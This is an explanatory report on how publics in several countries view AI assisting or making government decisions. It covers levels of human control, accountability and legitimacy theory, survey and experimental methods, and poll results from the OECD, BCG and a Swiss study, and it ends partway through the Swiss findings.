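# What publics in different countries think about AI assisting or governing: human control, accountability and legitimacy

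## Assisting, governing and being held to account: the basic ideas

Researchers who study public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (AI) in government examine what people in different countries will let AI do when the state decides something about them, and under whose supervision. Much of this research depends on the distinction between assisting and governing. AI assists when it informs, explains, summarises or recommends and a human makes the decision. It governs when it makes decisions or rules that bind people. Researchers also use older ideas from political theory, chiefly accountability and legitimacy, which have more specific meanings in scholarship than in everyday speech.

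### One claim at four levels of human control

Suppose an agency refuses a parent's claim for child benefit. Software's role in that decision can vary widely. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), a study of Swiss public opinion, distinguishes four levels of human control, any of which could apply to the parent's claim.

| Level | What happens to the claim | Who decides | Who could explain the refusal |
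|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only decision | A caseworker reads the file and applies the rules | The caseworker | The caseworker, from her own reasoning |
| Human decision with AI assistance | Software checks the file and recommends refusal; the caseworker agrees | The caseworker | The caseworker, so long as she understands the recommendation |
| AI decision that a human can overrule | Software refuses the claim; an official can reverse it | The software, unless the official steps in | The official, but only as to why she let the refusal stand |
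| Fully autonomous AI decision | Software refuses the claim and no one looks at the file | The software | Nobody who handled the case; at most the people who built or run the system |

AI assists at the second level and governs at the third and fourth.

Agencies use several levels of automation at once. At Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, machine translation assists specialists, and a human checks every translation before it enters a decision. Kela also awards child benefit and maternity grants with no human input. It does this only where the facts require no judgement, and it uses fixed rules taken from legislation rather than machine learning, so full automation need not involve anything most people would call AI. With each automated decision, Kela tells the applicant that it was automated and how to appeal. For student aid, Kela can automatically issue a proposed decision, which becomes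 final unless the student asks for a review.

The phrase "a human can overrule" can cover different arrangements. Baumann and colleagues told their respondents that at this level a human "should always check the decision and intervene if necessary". Under Kela's student-aid procedure, it is up to the student to notice a mistake and ask.

A human can also be present without affecting the decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addresses this in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The guidance counts human involvement as meaningful only if a person reviews every decision before it takes effect, has the authority and training to change it, and considers the data behind it. Spot checks are not enough, and neither is having designed the system. On that test, a caseworker who clicks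 "approve" on every recommendation leaves the claim at the fourth level. A decision that no one examines until the customer complains also fails the test, so the regulator would probably class something like the Finnish student-aid procedure as full automation.

The classification has legal effects. British rules that took effect on 5 February 2026 allow fully automated significant decisions, which were generally banned before, subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator's list of safeguards in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) includes information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome.

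### Accountability, and how it differs from control

When software refuses a claim on its own, no caseworker can explain the refusal. Some legislators have responded by making a person responsible for the system. Under the UK's *Social Security Act 1998*, a computer may make a benefit decision if an officer, or in some cases a contractor, is responsible for its operation. The barristers' magazine Counsel points out that Parliament passed this long before large language models were in common use. Finland introduced similar rules more recently. According to its transport agency, Traficom, legislation in force since 1 May 2023 covers the design and monitoring of automated decision-making, as well as liability for acts in office. In the KEHA Centre's *Instructions and support*, another Finnish body, which issues automated statements in unemployment benefit cases, reports that it has appointed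 the necessary responsible persons.

Whether a name on file amounts to accountability depends on how accountability is defined. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it narrowly, as a relation between two parties. An account giver has to explain and justify its conduct. An account holder, which Bovens calls a forum, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the account giver may face consequences. For the refused parent, the account giver would be the agency or one of its officials. The account holder could be a court, an ombudsman, an auditor or a parliament, each judging by its own criteria. Consequences need only be possible, and they range from fines and resignations to having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Bovens avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without the power to impose sanctions.

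Publishing the software's code would not be enough for accountability under this definition, because openness gives an account holder information but does not oblige anyone to answer questions.

People also use "accountable" as a compliment. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which officials show by behaving well, from accountability as a mechanism, through which somebody can call them to account. A respondent who tells a pollster that AI in government should be accountable might want the software to behave better, or might want someone to be legally answerable for it.

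Control means having power over what happens, through orders, rules, money or other means. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control over officials, but whether a person must answer for a decision is a separate question from whether that person controlled it. The Institute for Government's *Ministerial accountability* recounts the classic British example, the Crichel Down affair of 1954, in which a minister answered for something he had not controlled. A landowner's complaint of unfair treatment by the Ministry of Agriculture led to a public inquiry. The minister, Thomas Dugdale, had known nothing of what his officials did, but he told the House of Commons that he accepted full responsibility, and resigned. The reverse could happen in a benefits office, where an engineer who sets the score below which the software refuses a claim would have more control over outcomes than any caseworker,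 but might never face a claimant, a judge or a committee.

Having to answer for things one did not control can be a fairly weak constraint, though. The British parliament can vote to censure a minister, but the vote has no formal effect, and the prime minister makes the final decision on whether a minister has breached the code that sets out these duties.

A government can therefore change control without changing accountability, or the other way round. Letting an official overrule the software adds control, but it adds accountability only if someone can make that official explain herself. Naming an officer responsible for the computer gives the parent someone to hold to account, but each refusal is still just as automatic.

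Accountability is harder in large organisations, even without computers, because so many people work on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Scholars call this the problem of many hands. An account holder can try to hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, or each individual for what he or she contributed. Bovens finds the individual approach the most morally adequate, but automation complicates it the most. Philosophers discuss this worry as the "responsibility gap", and political scientists approach it through principal-agent theory, the study of delegation.

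### What perceived legitimacy is

Accountability mostly concerns what happens after a decision. Legitimacy concerns whether the decision-maker had any business deciding in the first place.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that they should accept its decisions. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate when its people believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). Many philosophers ask instead whether the power is justified. Polls cannot settle that, because a public may put up with an unjust welfare rule or resent a fair one. Starke and Lünich (2020) write in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* that citizens may regard an AI system as illegitimate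 even if it produces good results and runs openly and fairly.

The philosopher's question and the pollster's are related. The political theorist David Beetham argued against Weber that belief alone does not make power legitimate, because the power must also be justifiable in terms of what people believe. Survey researchers therefore have reason to ask what would make a decision rightful, as well as whether people approve of a particular decision.

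The usual way of classifying the sources of perceived legitimacy comes from studies of the European Union. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy from output legitimacy, terms that go back to David Easton's model of politics as a system that takes in demands and produces decisions. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, developed the idea of throughput legitimacy to cover what happens inside the system. She linked the three types to Abraham Lincoln's phrase about democracy. Input is government by and of the people, output is government for the people, and throughput is consultation with the people, "with" being her addition to Lincoln's prepositions.

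Applied to child benefit, the scheme looks like this:

- Input legitimacy rests on having a say. Parents can vote out the legislators who set the benefit rules.
- Throughput legitimacy rests on a fair and open process. The refused parent gets reasons that she can understand and contest.
- Output legitimacy rests on good results. Eligible families receive the right amount on time.

AI could weaken any of these. Starke and Lünich note that citizens may have no influence over the data and criteria a system uses, may be unable to follow its logic, and may doubt that it makes better policy. *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) uses the same scheme to classify the threats that algorithms pose to government legitimacy.

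*Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) places accountability under throughput, along with transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Scholars often assume that good results can make up for little participation, and that participation can make up for poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that a good process cannot make up for a lack of either, though a bad process can cast doubt on both. If they are right, an agency that wrongly refuses thousands of parents cannot restore its legitimacy by explaining each refusal well.

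Trust and acceptance are closely related to legitimacy, and surveys often ask about them instead. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, treat legitimacy as a sense of obligation or willingness to obey, and argue that it depends on a trustworthy government and fair procedures. Trust therefore helps produce legitimacy but is distinct from it. A parent may trust a program to do the sums correctly and still deny that a program should decide what her family receives. Baumann and colleagues distinguish acceptance from trust, and use the term for people's willingness to accept AI in a given decision or their objection to it. Acceptance requires less, since someone may accept an automated refusal simply because appealing is too much trouble.

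### How researchers measure opinion

A survey questions a few hundred or a few thousand people to learn about millions, so its results depend on who those people are. A representative sample resembles the population, and the surest way to get one is to draw names at random from a list that covers everybody. An online panel consists of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, often for small payments. They may be more comfortable with computers than their neighbours, which matters a lot when the subject is AI. Some studies use students, or workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and these groups are even less representative of the public.

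Polling companies try to correct the difference with quotas and weights. For the Swiss study, the company set quotas for age, gender and language region. It then weighted the answers, counting some people more than others, so that the sample also matched the population on education and political orientation. In the first round, 2,318 people began the questionnaire, 566 dropped out and 238 failed an attention check, a question about favourite colours that told them to tick red and green regardless of their preference. That left 1,514 people, of whom 740 had a university degree. Weighting can correct for too many graduates, but not for a characteristic that nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in technology.

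The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from surveying a sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who give an answer and n is the number surveyed. If half of 1,500 people give an answer, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 100, it is nearly 10 points. A comparison of two separate surveys includes the error of both, so with 1,500 people in each, a change of less than about 3.6 points could easily be chance. Weighting usually widens these margins somewhat. The formula is only a rough guide for volunteer panels because it assumes random selection, and it never covers the effects of wording. Baumann and colleagues told respondents to think of AI systems in use today and not of the machines in the Terminator films. Without such an instruction, people can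 picture whatever they like.

In a vignette experiment, people judge short descriptions whose details vary at random. One group might read that a computer refused a parent's claim and that an official could reverse the refusal, while another group reads the same story without the official. Because people are assigned to the versions at random, the groups are alike on average, and any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from mentioning the official. Martin and Waldman (2022) used this method in *Governing algorithmic decisions* to study how perceived legitimacy varies with the type of decision, the procedures that govern it, the input data and the errors in the outcome.

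A conjoint experiment varies several features at once and usually asks respondents to choose between options. For example, respondents might see two benefit systems that differ in accuracy, cost, speed and the right to a human review, pick one, and then repeat the task with new pairs. Suppose they choose systems with a human review 58% of the time and systems without one 42% of the time. The review then raises a system's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, averaged over all the other features, and researchers can compare that effect with those of accuracy or cost. For research on legitimacy, the method is limited because respondents must choose one system from each pair even if they would reject both. The results can therefore show which AI system people prefer without showing that they want any AI at all. Some researchers add a separate rating question to address this.

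A survey can show how many people in a population hold a view at a given date, in answer to a given question. An experiment can show whether changing an arrangement causes participants to judge it differently. Both mostly record what people say. Levi and colleagues distinguish willingness to obey from actual compliance, and a questionnaire about an imaginary refusal does not measure compliance.

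## Theories of why handing decisions to AI could weaken legitimacy

Political scientists and philosophers have offered several theories that experimenters can use to predict which details of a decision, such as a refused benefit claim, will matter most to people. Some think people will object to AI because they lose control over the decision, others because nobody is accountable for it or because nobody can understand how it was made. Others expect few objections if the results are good. Most of these theories are about what makes power rightful, so using them to predict public opinion assumes that ordinary people care about the same things as the theorists.

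### Delegating to an agent that has no intentions

Principal-agent theory is about one party, the principal, handing a task to another, the agent, who usually knows more about the work and may want something different. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that in 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting costs into three parts: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on reassuring the principal, and the residual loss from decisions the agent still makes differently from how the principal would have.

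*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies the theory to public administration, with the public as the ultimate principal. When an agency lets software process benefit claims, it passes on work that the public, through its politicians, had entrusted to it.

Wuttke and colleagues compare this arrangement with six assumptions that the political scientist Gary Miller listed in 2005, and conclude that each applies. Two fit easily, because what the software does affects the principal, and the principal cannot watch it directly and has to judge by outcomes. The other four fit less well. Miller's agent is self-interested and will shirk without the right incentives. Software has no interests, but biased training data or a vague objective can still push its outputs away from what the government wanted, and Wuttke and colleagues treat this as the equivalent.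 Miller's principal is a single body. Wuttke and colleagues give that role to policymakers and senior administrators, which is hard to reconcile with calling the public the ultimate principal, since a ministry may like software that the public dislikes. Miller also assumes that both sides know the rules and act rationally. Software is designed to meet the objective its developers set, but they cannot always predict how it will behave in a new situation. Finally, Miller's principal can dictate a take-it-or-leave-it contract. This assumption fits poorly even by the paper's own account, because governments often depend on outside vendors and standard tools.

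Wuttke and colleagues identify three tensions. Assessability is whether anyone can understand how the system reaches its decisions. A caseworker who does not understand a refusal cannot explain it to a parent. Dependency is whether the government could still take the work back, which becomes harder once the people who knew how to do it have left. Contestability is whether anyone can effectively challenge a decision. A formal right to human review may not be enough, since reviewers who are short of time tend to accept the system's decision. The theory already included a version of this problem for human agents. A principal wants a capable agent, but one far more competent than the principal is hard to supervise or overrule.

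These tensions could produce what Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success". For example, an agency might use software to handle routine claims. Payments arrive sooner, and people think better of the government. The agency then gives the software more to do and lets experienced caseworkers go. As use spreads, more people discover that nobody can explain why the agency refused their claim, that appeals have no effect, and that the agency can no longer return to the old system. They turn against both the AI and the government that introduced it.

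So the theory predicts that people will approve at first and that their approval will decline later. The decline is less certain. Few people had dealt directly with AI-run public services in May 2025, and when Wuttke and colleagues tested the theory in a UK experiment, they had to imitate the passage of time by telling respondents about the risks. People might instead get used to the software and stop thinking about it.

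Principals normally keep agents in line with rewards and punishments. An official knows that repeatedly refusing valid claims can lead to losing a promotion or a job, whereas software has nothing to lose. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, incentive pay "has no purchase" on an artificial agent, yet the agent's decisions still diverge from the principal's wishes. Nobody can specify an objective completely, and the agent may act on information that the principal never sees. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues more generally that economists and lawyers developed their ideas about agency for human beings, and that even working out what an AI agent "believes" is difficult.

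The problem the theory describes therefore applies to AI better than its solution does. An agency can retrain software or switch it off, but this corrects a fault without deterring the next one. It can also monitor the software closely or limit what it may do. Letting the software issue refusals without review saves caseworkers time but leads to more refusals that the agency would not have wanted. Only people, such as the vendor or the official who bought the system, can be punished. If the public reasons this way, people should care a good deal about whether someone can check and reverse the software's decisions, and very little about penalties for the software.

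### The responsibility gap

Punishment should fall on the people responsible, but Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. This principle is usually easy to apply to ordinary machines. A householder is responsible if a candle in normal use burns down the house, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that. An instruction manual transfers control to the user by explaining what the machine will do.

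Matthias argues that when a machine keeps learning while it works, nobody may have enough control over it to deserve blame for what it does. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias also thinks that society cannot realistically give up such machines.

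His argument does not apply to programs made of explicit rules, because people can inspect and correct them. The fixed rules that Finland's Kela uses for child benefit would therefore not create a gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers may have warned that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns will make choices they did not foresee. He argues that blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out, as a gunner does when firing a shell that may land off target. But the more the machine picks its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for what it attacks.

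Sparrow also rules out holding the machine responsible, because punishment requires suffering. Docking an AI's wages or destroying it might satisfy a desire for revenge, but it would not be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Requiring human approval would help for a while, but he expects combat to become too fast for it, and a pilot who relies on an AI's reading of the radar has already handed over part of the decision.

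Critics have challenged this argument in several ways. *Punishing Robots* presents punishing the machine as a solution. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that jurisdictions could sanction the AI itself, which might be useful where nobody can find an owner. According to Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Daniel Tigard thinks the idea of a gap is confused. He argues that if the harm traces back to a human, that human is responsible, and if it does not, nobody is a fitting target for blame, so there is no gap.

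Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), distinguishes answering for a harm from deserving blame for it. He proposes that a person is answerable if she caused a harm and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if she took every reasonable care. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but the parents can demand that he explain what happened, and he cannot decently reply that it had nothing to do with him. If the lorry drives itself, the people who may be answerable include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap others see, and thinks the difficulty is how to deal with so many answerable people, which is close to the old problem of many hands. The philosopher David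 Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, and Kiener says that his own argument is not conclusive.

For a benefits agency, Kiener's argument is more convincing than Matthias's or Sparrow's, because governments already work roughly as it describes. Dugdale resigned over Crichel Down, and British law makes an officer responsible for a benefits computer. Matthias and Sparrow give good reasons not to blame such people for everything the software does, but somebody can still be required to explain a refusal and put it right. War crimes are a harder case because explaining them does not replace a trial.

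Public reactions might not follow either side. The philosopher John Danaher argues that when people see harm they want to punish somebody, whether or not anyone deserves it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) write that people might then blame a programmer who did nothing wrong, that companies might steer the blame onto the robot, and that trust in the law might suffer if the wish for punishment often went unsatisfied. Sparrow assumed that most people would be reluctant to hold a machine morally responsible, but Kneer and Christen point to several experiments in which people blamed robots quite readily.

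If the responsibility gap drives public opinion, people should object most to AI making decisions that kill or punish people. Naming a responsible official should reduce these objections if people mainly want someone to answer for the decision, but it should help much less if they think the official is taking the blame for a machine.

### Algocracy: decisions that people cannot follow

Danaher's concern in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) applies even when decisions are entirely correct, whereas the responsibility gap matters once something has gone wrong. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the humans involved can do. He uses the term neutrally and does not mean a computer takeover.

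He models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Suppose that good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and that some people are better than others at reaching good outcomes. It seems to follow that those people should be in charge. Estlund resists this conclusion, because a government that coerces people owes them reasons they can understand. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts and argues as follows:

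1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both participation and understanding.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of those procedures.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Books may sit next to kitchen equipment, so workers need the algorithm to plot a route to any item. They know the purpose of the system but could not run it themselves. He expects the same thing in government on a larger scale, because trade secrets and official secrecy protect many systems, it is often impossible to see why a machine-learning program produced an output, and engineers build new algorithms on top of old ones.

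The first premise is easier to attack. A taxpayer might reasonably be satisfied to know that software picks out likely tax evaders, without knowing which factors it uses. Danaher replies that respect for citizens as moral equals requires that they be able to examine and criticise those factors, though not every technical detail. He accepts that citizens also depend on human experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, but regards this as a compromise that society should overcome if it can. Anyone content with that compromise has less reason to worry about algorithms, unless algorithms make it much worse.

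Danaher also worries about systems that only assist, since his definition includes those in which humans keep the final say. A caseworker cannot easily question a recommendation she does not understand, even if she is the one who approves it. Danaher does not think human review solves this problem. If the system is too complex, nobody can review it properly, and if specialists can, citizens and courts have to take their word for it, which brings back the problem of epistocracy.

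If the public shares these concerns, we would expect people to object even to a system that has been proven accurate. We would also expect them to prefer simple rules to an equally accurate machine-learning system, and to be uneasy about opaque recommendations even when a human signs them. Danaher does not want governments to abandon algorithms. He thinks the gains may be worth the loss of participation and understanding, but he wants people to be sure they can accept that loss.

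### The view that people mainly want good results

Danaher also sets out much of the opposing case. In some fields, algorithms have predicted outcomes better than human experts. Tax authorities are often short of staff, and software can search financial records for signs of evasion without tiring. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation can protect minorities by leaving less room for officials' prejudices. He also suggests that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority who expect human officials to favour them. Danaher does not endorse Zarsky's argument, because programmers can build prejudice into software, but he thinks careful design could reduce that prejudice.

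These are mostly appeals to output legitimacy, and they are stronger if citizens have little wish to take part. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse drew on a national survey and focus groups to argue that most Americans have weak views on most policies and little wish to be more involved in politics. In their account, people get angry when they suspect politicians of looking after themselves, and they tend to see debate and compromise as signs of this. Many would rather leave decisions to capable people who have nothing to gain. One survey question was whether government would run better if unelected experts made the decisions.

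The book does not discuss AI, but its argument is easy to extend to it. Software has no career to advance and no donors or relatives to favor. Where people think their politicians are corrupt or incompetent, they might regard decisions by AI as more legitimate than current ones. On this view, support for AI should rise with distrust of politicians and with evidence that AI performs well. Explanations and rights of appeal should matter mainly as ways to catch mistakes.

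This extension has weak points. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found that people wanted decision-makers who had empathy and no selfish motives, and software can at best meet the second requirement. Their respondents also wanted to be able to step in if things went badly, even if they had no plans to do so, and a system that the government could not withdraw would not allow that. The companies that sell the software and the politicians who specify it also have their own interests, even if the software may have none, so its appeal as an honest official could disappear once people ask who set it up.

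AI can improve results without reducing the public's say in decisions. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) note that language-processing tools can identify citizens' concerns and bring regional opinion into consideration. If politicians then make the decision, AI is assisting them, and even someone who shares Danaher's concern about participation might welcome its help.

### Observations that would separate the theories

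The theories often agree that people will dislike a bad system. They differ more about which improvements would win people over.

| If respondents learn that... | Loss of control (principal-agent theory) | Responsibility gap | Algocracy | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes fewer errors than officials | Objections persist if nobody can check or reverse its decisions | Objections persist where an error could do serious harm | Objections persist | Objections mostly disappear |
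| The agency can explain each decision | Objections fall | Little change unless someone also answers for the decision | Objections fall | Little change |
| A named official must answer for the decision | Objections fall if she can also correct it | Objections fall, unless she looks like a scapegoat | Little change if she cannot explain it | Little change |
| The system has worked well for years | Support rises, then falls as dependence grows | Little change | Little change | Support keeps rising |

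The row on errors offers the most direct test, but its result would be easy to misread. Suppose a survey tells people that software wrongly refuses 2% of claims and caseworkers wrongly refuse 5%, and most people still want the caseworkers. They may care about procedure, or they may not believe the figures. Asking them afterwards how many mistakes they expect each to make would help tell these explanations apart. It would also help to start with decisions that have an agreed right answer. Anyone can check whether software added up a family's income correctly, but whether a welfare budget is correct depends on what a person wants from it. A claim that AI is "more accurate" about budgets may therefore mean very little to respondents.

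Researchers could also tell one group that an AI system refuses claims without giving reasons, and another that a panel of human experts does so with the same error rate. If both groups objected equally, that would suggest that the secrecy bothers people, as Danaher would expect. If people objected more to the AI, neither secrecy nor poor results could explain the difference. The lack of anyone to hold responsible and a dislike of machines would then become more likely explanations.

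The results also depend on whom the AI would replace. People who prefer AI to their members of parliament may only be expressing contempt for those politicians. Researchers can check this by asking the same people whether they would also prefer AI to a judge or caseworker they trust.

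## Surveys on AI in public administration

The largest surveys on AI in public administration ask about government agencies in general, not about a choice between software and a caseworker the respondent trusts, so respondents have to imagine the specific situation. Some surveys ask what people expect to happen and others ask what people would accept or prefer, and the same person can answer these questions quite differently.

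### Confidence in results and in safeguards

In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked people how well they thought their governments would use AI. Respondents first read a short explanation that governments increasingly use AI, and were asked to consider both benefits and risks. They then rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that agencies would achieve six things. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts a rating of 6 or more as confident.

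| What agencies might achieve when they use AI | Share confident, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final authority in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

More people expect good results (output legitimacy, the top two rows) than a good process (throughput legitimacy, most of the other rows). The top and bottom rows differ by only 11 points, though, and fewer than half of respondents held even the most common expectation.

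Across the OECD, 37% were confident that humans would keep the final say in "critical" areas, which respondents had to define for themselves, 36% were not, and the rest were neutral or did not know. The question measures whether people expect government to keep control, not whether they want it to. Someone who badly wants an official to decide benefit claims but distrusts the ministry might report low confidence, and so might someone who expects software to take over and is pleased about it. The result therefore does not show that the 36% would give up human control, and many of them may be worried about losing it.

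The largest group, 35% of respondents, was confident about none of the six. Another 25% were confident about one or two, 19% about three or four, and 22% about five or six. The OECD calls the first group "very skeptical", which probably overstates their skepticism, because a person who answers 5 or "don't know" to everything is also counted as confident about none. Up to a quarter of respondents gave one of those answers on each item. Many respondents knew little about AI, and only 40% said they understood it well enough to explain it to somebody else.

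In an earlier OECD survey, *Risks That Matter* (2024), which covered social benefits more directly, 40% of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve applications was good for the people who use social programmes, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were uncertain. "Help process and approve" could describe software that checks a parent's file for a caseworker or software that awards the money itself, so the question does not distinguish AI assisting from AI governing. Fewer than half (44%) were confident that AI would be used to assess benefit applications only when that was safe and trustworthy.

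People also seem to trust government less with their data when it uses AI. In 2025, 52% thought it likely that a public agency would use their data only for legitimate purposes, while 32% were confident that agencies using AI would protect personal information. The wording may explain part of the gap, because the AI question also covered unauthorised access, which can happen even when an agency itself uses data legitimately.

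### Reasons people accept for letting an algorithm decide

*Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) examines what people would accept. It combines a 2019 Canadian survey with one of 15 European countries from March and April 2020, covering almost 17,000 people in all. Both surveys took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

The survey made it unusually clear to respondents that an algorithm would replace a human decision-maker in each of its examples. These included choosing whose tax return to audit, which small business gets a government loan and who goes first on a hospital waiting list. Respondents then judged whether eight possible reasons for doing this were acceptable.

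A narrow majority (55.6%) accepted at least five of the eight reasons. Reducing fraud against the government was acceptable to 64%, while making decisions faster, at 47%, was the only reason without majority support. Nineteen percent accepted all eight reasons, and another 19% accepted none. Sidhu and colleagues counted "not sure" as a refusal, so these figures probably do not overstate support.

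This result may overstate support for AI that governs, because someone can agree that cutting fraud would be a good reason to use an algorithm without believing that the algorithm would cut fraud. The question also did not mention what would happen to people whom the algorithm wrongly suspected.

A differently worded question produced a very different result at about the same time. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Grzymek and Puntschuh, who asked people in several European countries to choose between two statements. The first was that algorithms are preferable because they make more objective decisions that are the same for everyone. The second was that algorithms might be objective, but that the respondent felt uneasy about computers making decisions "about me" and preferred humans. Respondents chose the second statement by 64% to 16%. Some may have chosen it because it sounded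 more balanced. Still, it allowed people to accept that algorithms have a major advantage and reject them anyway, which doesn't fit well with the theory that the public mainly wants good results.

Five of the eight reasons concerned efficiency, such as making better use of public money, and three concerned fairness, such as keeping officials' biases out of decisions. Respondents on the right accepted more of the efficiency reasons than those on the left, who accepted more of the fairness reasons. When all eight were taken together, political leaning made no discernible difference. A pollster who mentioned only cost savings or only bias could therefore make AI in government look like a right-wing or left-wing cause.

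### Routine tasks, complex tasks and catching fraud

People distinguish between the tasks a public agency might give to AI. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, surveyed online panels in the UK and Japan in November 2024 and analysed 987 British and 2,157 Japanese responses. Respondents rated their support for AI performing "simple routine tasks" and "complex tasks" in public administration from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support).

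In the UK the average was 2.72 for routine tasks and 2.23 for complex ones. In Japan it was 3.08 and 2.75. Pickering and colleagues conclude that people in both countries are relatively open to AI in routine administration, but only the Japanese average for routine tasks is above the scale's midpoint of 3, and only slightly. The average British respondent leaned against AI even for routine tasks. Individual answers varied widely, so there were many supporters in both countries.

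They interpret the lower support for complex tasks as reluctance to let AI make decisions that require discretion. That is plausible, but the questions mentioned complexity, not discretion. Calculating a pension after a career in three countries is complex but may require no judgement, while deciding whether a parent had a good excuse for missing a deadline is simple to describe but depends almost entirely on judgement. The survey also introduced both kinds of task as uses of AI "in politics", which might have put some people off.

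Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked about more specific tasks in 44 countries. BCG is a consultancy that works for governments, so it has a commercial interest in their buying more technology, and its report, *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity* (Carrasco, Littig and colleagues, 2026), urges them to move quickly. The survey ran online among people who called themselves regular internet users, who may differ considerably from everyone else in countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh. The report's description of the results as representative of the general population is therefore hard to accept.

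Of nine tasks, respondents were most comfortable with chatbots and similar tools that give people access to information and services at any hour (66%). They were least comfortable with automated decisions to grant approval or access to public services, but 52% were still comfortable with these and 41% were not. A small majority therefore accepted what looks like AI governing. However, BCG asked only about automated decisions to grant something, not about refusals. Few people would object to being awarded a benefit automatically, as when Kela's software awards child benefit overnight.

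Fraud detection does not fit the idea that people resist AI more when the consequences are more serious. In the BCG survey, 63% were comfortable with AI that detects fraud in benefit claims or tax returns and follows it up automatically. Fraud was also the most widely accepted reason in the 2019–20 surveys. A false accusation of fraud can do much more harm than a slow permit, but most respondents probably don't imagine being accused themselves.

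General questions about AI can also produce much more hostile answers than questions about a particular tool. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports on a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for Nesta, an innovation charity, in which 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector, and 40% trusted the public sector to use it responsibly. In Nesta's discussions of specific tools, however, 83% of participants felt positive about social workers using Magic Notes, which takes notes for them. These participants had learned about the tool first, so the two results are not directly comparable. Magic Notes also only assists social workers, while people asked about AI in the public sector may picture a system that decides whether to take a child into care.

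### How much human control people want

Few surveys let people choose a level of human control, but Baumann and colleagues did so in Switzerland in early 2022 and again in the summer of 2023, with about 1,500 people each time. Respondents picked the best way to make each of seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing a job applicant for interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. The table gives the average share of respondents who picked each option across the seven decisions.

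| Preferred way to decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Human decides with AI assistance | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI decides, a human checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |

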